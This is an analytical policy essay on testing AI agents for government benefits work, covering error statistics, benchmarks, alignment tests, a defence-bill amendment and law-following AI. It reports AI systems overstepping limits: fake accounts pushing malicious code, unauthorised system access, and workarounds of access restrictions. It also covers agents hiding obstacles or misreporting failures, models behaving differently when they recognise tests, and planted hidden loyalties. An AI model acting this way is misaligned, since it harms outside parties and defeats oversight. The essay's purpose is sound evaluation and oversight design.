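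### How much testing is enough

It takes a large test to show that a system's error rate is low. If a system gets a proportion p of claims wrong, the chance that it decides n independent claims without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So if the office finds no errors in n claims, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. With no errors in 300 claims, it can rule out an error rate above about 1% at that confidence level. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 claims with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

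A large benefits agency has that many old claims on file, though a small licensing board may not. For the most dangerous failures, testing alone cannot realistically show that a system is reliable enough. Aviation regulators in the United States aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such an error to prove it had met that target. Aviation engineers therefore also model how each part could fail, which is easier to do for a valve than for a language model.

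The formula is valid only if the test claims are independent and representative. Three thousand claims reworded ten times each are not 30,000 independent tests, and claims from before a change in the law may not represent current ones. Failures in real use also tend to vary more than simple formulas predict. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars seemed to improve slightly, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variability, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. The formula also requires the system to behave the same way when nobody is testing it, which is a question of alignment.

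A test also requires correct answers to check against. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in an airline benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. A benefits office faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its examiners wrongly refused a fifth of past claims, so their decisions cannot serve as the answer key for a test meant to detect one error in 10,000. The office would have to pay experts to decide thousands of claims again.

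Rare cases need separate tests. If one claim in 10,000 involves a parent with shared custody across two countries, a random sample of 30,000 will contain about three of them. The office should deliberately collect several hundred such claims and report the result separately. Pan and colleagues recommend this approach, which engineers call accelerated testing, because random tests seldom include the conditions that account for most of the risk.

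Test results also go out of date when a system changes. Pan and colleagues propose that the operator document every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and retest whatever the change affects. OMB requires agencies to plan reassessments after a "significant modification", which it defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An office often cannot tell whether an update has done that until it reruns the evaluation. Rerunning a few hundred claims after each update would catch large changes with little effort, and the office could save the full test for updates that fail this check.

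### Errors over many steps

An AI agent has to get every step of a task right, or notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time at each step and processing a claim takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent would complete about 60% of claims (0.99⁵⁰) without an error on average. To raise that to 99%, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

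Real agents may do better or worse than this calculation suggests. An agent that caught and fixed half of its own errors would finish about 78% of claims cleanly. Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult claims, leaving more of the others error-free. But some mistakes cannot be undone. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong doctor, noticing the mistake at the next step does not reverse the disclosure.

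A common way to reduce errors is to have a second agent check the first. A checker that misses one error in ten will cut the error rate by nine tenths only if the two agents make different mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliability of components without evidence that the failures are independent. An office that wants an independent check may need a different model, a fixed rule or a person.

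The agent's freedom to act matters as much as its error rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and that an organisation could demand minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to an official who reads everything it writes, but it would be unacceptable if it issued the refusals itself.

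### What tests of current models cover

Agencies usually cannot look up the answer in a published benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, started from theories of public administration and asked what a benchmark would have to contain to be useful to a government body. They settled on these requirements:

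- it tests connected steps of a process, as well as isolated questions;
- its tasks and data are realistic;
- its tasks occur in the public sector or come under similar legal demands;
- it reports cost;
- it reports fairness, such as differences in performance between groups.

The proposed standards call for connected steps partly because of past failures. Studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and of MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, often conclude that officials concentrated on the decision itself and neglected the work before and after it.

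The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of leading machine-learning conferences and found about 1,300 papers. A language model labelled the papers against the criteria, and the researchers labelled 54 by hand to refine and check its work. No benchmark met every criterion. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a connected process specific to the public sector, but they covered court work, climate finance, logistics and security, so they would be of little use to a benefits office.

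The exact counts are uncertain. The language model's labels agreed poorly with the human labels on whether a benchmark tested a connected process. The model applied that label about three times as often as the human labellers did, so eight looks like an overestimate. But it rated fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector than they did, so it may have missed some suitable ones. Even with generous allowance for both errors, very few benchmarks are suitable.

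Commercial interest may not fill the gap. GDPx, a benchmark of professional work from November 2026, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark leaves out government because its makers wanted the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact.

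The nearest evidence therefore comes from other kinds of office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at well-defined work, such as data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A benefits agent could make a similar mistake by running out of time on long files and recording that the claimants had supplied no evidence.

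In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the employee standard. The results show that a model can meet most of an employer's requirements on average and still, without help, produce no finished work that the employer would accept. The eleven tasks all came from one research group, however, and we cannot use them to predict how a model would decide benefit claims, which are more repetitive and follow written rules.

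Older evidence suggests that AI models have particular trouble with legal work. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), models succeeded less often at tasks from skilled legal and IT roles than at text tasks from construction and maintenance. Fortune also reports that the consulting firm Deloitte gave government clients in Australia and Canada two reports in 2025 that both contained fabrications. According to Pan and colleagues, the Australian report included a made-up court quotation. Earlier, New York City's chatbot for businesses had advised people to break the law.

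### Compared with what?

Officials can compare a system with perfection, with the way the office works now, or with the best alternative they could afford. The choice often determines whether the system passes. Model B wrongly decides 150 of 1,000 claims, against 200 for the examiners, so it falls short of perfection but improves on current practice. But if a second examiner could reread every refusal for the same money and bring the errors down to 100, the office should hire the examiner instead.

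OMB asks for the comparison with current practice in the impact assessment, which must also consider the effects of not using AI. This is a sensible minimum, because a rule that demanded perfection would leave the 200 errors uncorrected and claimants waiting just as long. But the test is easier to pass where an office already performs badly, so an office that has neglected its examiners for years could justify almost any software.

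Comparing with the best alternative avoids this problem, as long as the agency could really carry out that alternative. It also forces officials to consider cheap options that no vendor sells, such as a clearer form. For irreversible harm, a relative test is not enough, and the office also needs an absolute limit.

Whichever comparison it uses, the office should look at whom the errors affect. Model B might correct 110 of the examiners' 200 mistakes and make 60 new ones. The total falls to 150, but 60 people whom the examiners would have treated correctly are worse off, and they may have something in common.

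Most of these comparisons need a figure for human error, and few offices have one. An office can get one by asking experts to decide a sample of old claims again without seeing the original decisions. It should then test officials working with the model, since that is what claimants will encounter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo on defence purchasing, recommends testing human-AI teams for this reason. Even a good official and a good model can work badly together. In one military research programme on air combat, for example, expert pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

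### One model in many offices

Human errors vary from office to office, but a shared model makes the same errors in every office that uses it. Suppose 100 offices each decide 10,000 claims, and one claim in 1,000 contains an unusual foreign pension statement. If the clerks in one office misread such statements, ten people suffer. If all 100 offices use a model that misreads them, 1,000 people do, and an applicant who moves to another district gets the same wrong answer there.

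A shared model can also weaken appeals. If an examiner and a reviewer each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claims, and their errors are independent, both will refuse about one eligible claim in 400. If the reviewer relies on the model that made the first decision, the figure could be close to one in 20. Complaints are also less likely to expose the error, because no neighbouring office is deciding similar claims correctly.

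An agency can fix a shared fault everywhere with a single correction, which is much faster than retraining clerks in 100 offices, but it has to discover the fault first. It could introduce the model in a few offices before the others, and permanently set aside a small random share of claims for officials to decide without the model. Those claims would reveal errors that the model makes everywhere, and would keep the figure for human performance up to date.

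### Whether the institution is ready

The fraud detector produced 58,500 flags. If one investigator can check 500 flags a year, the office needs 117 investigators to check them all in a year. With 30 investigators, the detector's error rates are the same, but the office can check only 15,000 flags, and the other 43,500 claimants either wait or lose their payments without a check.

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes that public bodies assess themselves as well as the model. They would check whether the approvals, workflow and staff training are in place, whether they can obtain representative data, whether qualified people can review and overrule the output, whether funding will continue after the pilot, and whether the legal basis is clear.

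The proposal grew out of two projects in a large public school system. One model estimated children's body measurements from photographs so that staff could refer children who might need help. The team collected data at one school and built an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took more than six additional months because each site had to agree. The other model listened to children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before a wider launch, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a way to avoid stigmatising labels, and somewhere to send the children the model identified. Both projects remained in testing or small pilots, even though the technology looked promising.

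Legara and colleagues deliberately assign a stage rather than an overall score: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader use. Some gaps block deployment, such as doubt about whether the institution may lawfully share the data, while others only limit its scale. Two cases show that these obstacles occur, but not how common they are or where to set a cutoff. This flexibility means an official who is keen to proceed can describe a serious gap as one to monitor. An agency could reduce that risk by listing the blocking conditions, alongside the error limits, before the project starts.

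### Do fixed thresholds age too quickly?

A pass mark based on today's models may soon be useless. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. If a regulation named one of the flawed benchmarks, agencies might have to use it for years, and vendors would have a strong incentive to train for it.

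The objection is a good reason not to name a benchmark or a score in a regulation, but it has much less force against a limit based on the task. "At most 1 in 1,000 eligible people wrongly refused" is as reasonable for a model released next year as for one released last year, because the limit depends on what a refusal does to a claimant. The claims used for testing can change every few months without changing the limit. Epoch's method is similar. Hong and colleagues kept the same standard for a chart but removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

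Task limits take more work than benchmark scores because someone has to collect new claims, decide them correctly, keep them away from vendors, and start again when the law changes. Experts have not agreed how often to retest a system in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo proposing that the Department of Defense set standard safety thresholds when it buys AI. The office may do better to retest when the vendor changes the model, the law changes, or the mix of claims shifts than to follow a fixed schedule. It should also tighten the limit when a better alternative becomes affordable, since an error rate that was the best available in 2026 may cause needless harm by 2028.

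## What an alignment standard would require

Reliability test results carry over to real claims only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. A simple scoring formula cannot distinguish test claims from real ones, so an office that tests one mainly has to choose representative claims. A frontier model may detect a test from an invented address or an oddly tidy file, and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

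Suppose an AI agent in the benefits office exceeds its authority on 1% of the claims it takes to be real, and never on claims it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of test claims, a test of 30,000 will include 1,500 that it takes to be real, and it will exceed its authority on about 15 of those. The office will measure a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. If the agent recognises 99.99% of test claims, the office will probably see no violations and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A larger test of the same kind would make the office more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

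### Models that recognise tests

In November 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, though the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these results mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be right, but a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so evaluation awareness makes a good score less informative without showing that the model is hiding anything.

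Even the people who run a test can disagree about why a model scored well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested. A benefits office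 that sees only the scores could not tell which explanation is right.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the systems were real. A model that believes nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so a standard should require the same conduct whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

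### Four demands an agency could test

No purchasing officer can certify that a model is "aligned" in general. An agency could instead break the idea into narrower demands and decide in advance what counts as failing each one. In the benefits office they might look like this:

| Demand | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within granted authority | The agent needs a medical file that only a supervisor may open | It gets the file by another route |
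| Report obstacles and mistakes truthfully | Testers remove the doctor's letter from the file | It decides the claim without mentioning the gap |
| Accept correction and shutdown | An official stops the agent halfway through a batch | It carries on, or resumes the work elsewhere |
| Hold no concealed loyalty | Two files differ only in who gains from the decision | It decides them differently |

OpenAI already measures something close to the first requirement, with a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds in normal use, exceeded the authorised target 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. An agency would want to know whether OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions, and how many times, since a model with a true violation rate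 of about 3% could still show no violations in 100 trials. It would also want a test that OpenAI had not designed. OpenAI based this one on a July incident in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it had good reason to train the next model against that particular failure.

Tasks that cannot be completed within the rules are a good choice for such tests, because agents tend to overstep when they get stuck. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case:

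- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. But the cases arose in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, and no agency had deployed the agents involved. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

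In most of these cases Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but also that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The agency is therefore partly responsible for making the limits clear. A clerk knows from custom whether it is acceptable to look up a claimant in another department's database, but an agent may need to be told. The office can hardly fail an agent for exceeding limits that nobody wrote down.

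A model that oversteps its authority less often may not be more honest. In simulated workplaces, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. A single alignment score would have averaged the improvement with the decline. The decline could matter more to a claimant. If a doctor's letter is missing, an agent may refuse the claim for lack of medical evidence without mentioning the letter, and the official who reads the summary will have no reason to look for it.

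OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer. The office should therefore test the agent with the instructions and tools it will actually use, since testing the model without them may make the agent look better or worse than it is. The office could remove documents from several hundred old files and count how often the agent fails to mention that they are missing.

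The office can shut the agent down without relying on the model's cooperation. If the agent reaches the benefits database through an access key that the office controls, an official can end its access by cancelling the key. Tests are still useful for detecting less obvious resistance, such as arguing against a correction with false claims or quietly restoring an earlier decision the next day. An agent can accept correction without obeying every order, and whether a government's AI should refuse unlawful orders is a separate dispute. The office also has to specify whose corrections count, because an agent that accepts them from anyone with a password gives a rogue official a great deal of power.

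Concealed loyalty is the hardest of the four to test for, because the model would behave normally on almost every file and depart from the rules only when that helped whoever had shaped it. It might favour its vendor's products in a tender, steer auditors away from a faction's donors, or follow one official's private wishes over the office's rules. An open political slant, the concern behind the US requirement that models be ideologically neutral, is easier to test for because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions.

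Paired files will expose crude favouritism, but they are much less useful if the loyalty depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one file in 100,000, a random test of 3,000 files has about a 3% chance of including it. Random testing will in practice never find a trigger phrase chosen to be unguessable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low, but covers the subject in less than a page.

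An agency would therefore have to examine how the vendor made the model as well as how the model behaves. It could ask who could change the training data, whether one employee could do so alone, and whether an independent team searched the finished model for planted behaviour. The vendor holds most of that evidence, which is a problem if the suspected loyalty is to the vendor. For sensitive decisions, such as a tender in which the vendor's partners are bidding, the agency could compare the output of models from two unrelated companies, or keep AI out of the decision.

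### Representative Foushee's amendment

The closest legislative proposal to an alignment standard for government comes from Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) proposed several prohibitions on defence spending in that year's defence authorisation bill. Two concern human control of AI, and the others concern surveillance and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

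One of the two amendments would deny funds to any advanced AI system that the Secretary of Defense has determined to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control". This includes any system that has shown it can resist being shut down, get around oversight or "prevent reliable termination of its operation". The amendment leaves the test for this to the Secretary, who would have a year to create one by regulation, with defined criteria, a standard of evidence and a testing protocol. The contractor would receive notice of a proposed finding and a chance to respond, and the Secretary would have to reconsider each finding at least every two years.

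This bar has no effect until the Secretary makes a finding. The Secretary runs the department that wants to use the systems, and the text gives no one outside the department a way to demand a finding. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on AI risks within 180 days, publish an unclassified summary, and certify every year that the bars still suited the risk.

The other bar has the opposite problem, because it requires no finding at all. It would cover any advanced system that is designed for certain acts without human authorisation, that "demonstrates the capability" for them, or that could perform them after foreseeable use or modification. The acts include:

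- materially improving its own capabilities;
- resisting shutdown, evading oversight or materially deceiving those who control it, whether or not it succeeds;
- copying itself, or acquiring computing power or money above a set limit;
- stealing or destroying data on critical infrastructure networks.

Read literally, this wording would probably exclude every leading model. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its newest models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". A lawyer could cite either as a demonstration. Leading models would also meet the definition of "advanced", which starts at 10²³ computing operations in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 took about three times that. The Pentagon would have to give up frontier models or read "capability" so narrowly that the bar had little effect.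 The wording also undercuts Foushee's other bar, because giving a contractor notice and a hearing over resistance to shutdown is pointless if the same conduct already rules out the system.

A rule about behavior and controls would be more workable than one about capability. It would specify how often a system may exceed its authority on tasks designed to elicit that behavior, and what controls must remain if it does. Capability is easier to establish, because a single successful escape in a laboratory proves that a model can escape, whereas its usual behavior is hard to learn from tests if it can recognize them. But a capable model inside strict limits may be safer than a weaker one with broad access.

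Foushee submitted the revised text, dated 23 June 2026, to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may debate. It is unclear whether the committee allowed a vote, so the wording is best treated as a proposal. According to a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the previous year's defence act had already required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. Such a framework could provide the tests a Secretary's finding would depend on.

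### What outside reviewers can establish

Any such finding would need evidence from the companies that make frontier models. Anthropic has published a lot of this evidence. In its August report, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

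Part of Anthropic's August argument is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each of these alone shows at most that such misalignment is "unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could weaken at least the alignment tests and the experience of earlier models, since Anthropic may have judged those models by tests they also recognised. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

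Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

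This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The reasoning matters more to a government buyer than the conclusion, because reassurance based on a model's limited capability stops being valid as models improve. An agency may sign a contract for several years while the vendor replaces the model every few months.

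METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the company's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and its summary of the answers counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own evaluations. An agency that read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion without adequate evidence for it.

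Reviewers with better access may be unable to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A government could ask to see such material in confidence, as it does with weapons designs, though that would help the agency and not the public. The White House has also declined to publish its own framework for evaluating frontier AI, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79*.

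### Could verified alignment replace procedure?

If officials could verify what an AI system was trying to do, they might need fewer of the procedures that now constrain agencies. Caputo (2026) raises this possibility in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a history of American administrative law since 1887. Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts decide. The law has therefore required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, so that a judge can check how an agency reached a decision without redoing the science.

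These procedures have become a burden of their own. In Caputo's example, changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.
- A rule on material changes would specify when updating a model amounts to changing the regulation it applies, and so requires public process.
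- Courts would give "deference to audit", accepting an agency's use of AI more readily if the agency had audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The saving comes from reusing one audit for many decisions. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the office decides a million claims a year. One audit then adds $2 to each claim, whereas having an official spend ten minutes on every file costs about $10 a claim. If the vendor changes the model every month and each change requires a full new audit, the audits cost $24 a claim and the saving disappears. The saving therefore depends heavily on how large a change must be to count as material.

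None of this requires verifying alignment, which Caputo treats separately as a "more speculative" possibility. Advances in alignment research, in examining a model's internal workings, and in supervising systems more capable than their overseers might one day allow substantive checks that are impossible with human officials. Overseers could then assess directly whether a decision was sound and properly motivated, and rely less on the paper trail.

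The comparison with human officials is the strongest part of the case. In an afternoon, an office can have a model decide the same claim 1,000 times with only the claimant's nationality changed, which is impossible with a human examiner. On a narrow question like whether nationality affects decisions, such a test can already provide better evidence than an examiner's written reasons, which the examiner may compose after making up their mind.

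Alignment is a much broader claim, and there is no agreed way to check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. Cotra recommends that outside investigators spend less effort certifying companies' claims and more producing and publishing evidence. If Cotra is right, a court that deferred to an alignment audit today would mostly be deferring to the auditor's judgment.

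Procedures such as appeals also protect claimants from errors that no auditor thought to look for, even if the model behaved perfectly in every test. An audit could reasonably replace a procedure that serves the same purpose as the audit, such as separate paperwork on the model's accuracy for each decision. But it would be reckless to give up appeals because of an alignment result that the vendor's own reviewers consider inadequate.

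### What an agency could demand now

Limited permissions should come first, because they don't depend on the model's honesty or on anyone's ability to measure it. The benefits agent might be allowed to read one claimant's file at a time and to draft refusals but not issue them, with no access to the open internet. After its October findings, Anthropic similarly switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But a clerk has to do the work the agent isn't allowed to do, such as writing to a doctor, so the office may want to widen the agent's permissions gradually as evidence from real use accumulates.

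Vendors already produce some of the evidence an agency needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, avoids deception and behaves properly in realistic workplaces, and includes outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. For each result, an agency should ask how many trials there were, which safeguards were on, how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and whether the tested version is the one for sale. The agency can then run its own tests on old case files, which are more realistic because they come from real work. It can also check a random sample of the agent's live decisions.

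Outside evaluators need enough access to reach conclusions that differ from the vendor's, and the freedom to publish them. At a minimum, they should be able to disclose when a vendor has removed evidence, as METR did. METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over tests of one model at a time. This would suit governments, since dozens of agencies may buy from the same few vendors and could share one assessment of each.

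Logs are useful only if someone can find the right ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access by its models and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious. An agency should know in advance where every agent's records are and keep its own copies where neither the agent nor the vendor can alter them.

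Incident reports should separate what happened from the vendor's explanation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were best understood as caused by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the company later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Grading incidents on a fixed scale would leave less room for such arguments. METR grades them on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's intended limits and on how deceptive it was. A contract could require a report on any incident above a certain grade on either measure, however little harm it caused.

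The contract also needs a deadline for searching the logs, since an incident can't be reported until someone finds it. The fourth case of unauthorised access dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not come across the transcripts containing it until August. In seven months, a benefits agent that made up evidence could put false statements into thousands of files.

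## Should government AI refuse unlawful orders?

An AI agent can stay within its permissions, report every obstacle and stop when an official tells it to, and still carry out a criminal order from someone entitled to instruct it. If that person is the danger, a more obedient agent is more dangerous. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that, in the extreme case, a perfectly aligned AI that loyally serves someone staging a coup would be catastrophic.

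*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. The article belongs to a young field that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls "legal alignment".

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but only within the law. An AI henchman is also loyal, but it breaks the law when the benefit to its principal outweighs the risk of getting caught. It may still look law-abiding most of the time. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

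The proposal does not require perfect obedience to every statute. An agent must not commit murder or violate constitutional rights, but jaywalking laws matter much less. It may also sometimes act when the law is uncertain. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are most concerned about agents that exercise the state's coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and prisons. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks probably does not need the same safeguard. Benefit decisions fall in between, since wrongly denying a claim can take away a person's income.

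The argument has four steps:

1. Officials who may refuse an unlawful order are a check on abuse of power.
2. Replacing those officials with obedient agents removes the check.
3. Punishment after the fact does not deter software.
4. The agents must therefore refuse by design.

### Do officials' refusals protect anyone?

In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought believes their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

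Human officials can refuse unlawful orders, but they often go along with abuses. Human staff at the Dutch tax authority did not prevent the benefits scandal. Refusal is most useful as a check when an unlawful plan needs many people. Suppose a plan needs ten officials, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real officials influence each other, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. If ten copies of one AI model replaced these officials, they would probably all refuse or all obey.

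*Law-Following AI* illustrates the loss of this check with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to a team of military cyber agents, without it reaching a human officer who could refuse it. The agents hack the rival candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge.

An agency could avoid this by keeping people in such posts. *Law-Following AI* leaves open a ban on agents in some government work but gives reasons to doubt the idea: the public would miss out on better services, the government may need AI to oversee other AI, and foreign rivals may not limit their own use. These reasons are stronger for office work than for killing or detaining people. A government could automate most of a process and still require a named officer to order an arrest or a strike. This would preserve part of the check, though not if the officer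 sees only a summary that the agents wrote.

### Why not punish the person who gave the order?

Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes treating an agent as a tool. The user would be responsible for what it does, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf, unless it departs wildly from its instructions. Courts would settle difficult cases one at a time under the existing law on people who act for others, so judges could learn from real disputes instead of relying on one group of experts to foresee them. If this worked in government, fear of punishment would restrain the official giving the order, and the law would not need a way to punish the software.

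Government immunity weakens this answer. In an example from *Law-Following AI*, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. The state is immune and the medical staff believed the note, so the prisoner gets no compensation.

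Congress or a state legislature could close much of this gap by allowing people to sue the government for what its agents do, and the article suggests a version of this. But money cannot undo a killing, and victims of secret surveillance may never learn that they have a claim. The case for preventing irreversible or hidden harm is therefore strong even if legislators improve the remedies. A right to sue might do almost as much good as prevention when an office wrongly refuses a benefit, because the office can pay it later.

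### Refusal as a condition of deployment

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government AI agents only on condition that they follow the law. Congress would specify which laws the agents must follow and how an agency proves compliance. The agency would have to evaluate an agent before deploying it. The longer article adds that the agency could not deploy an agent that scored below a set minimum.

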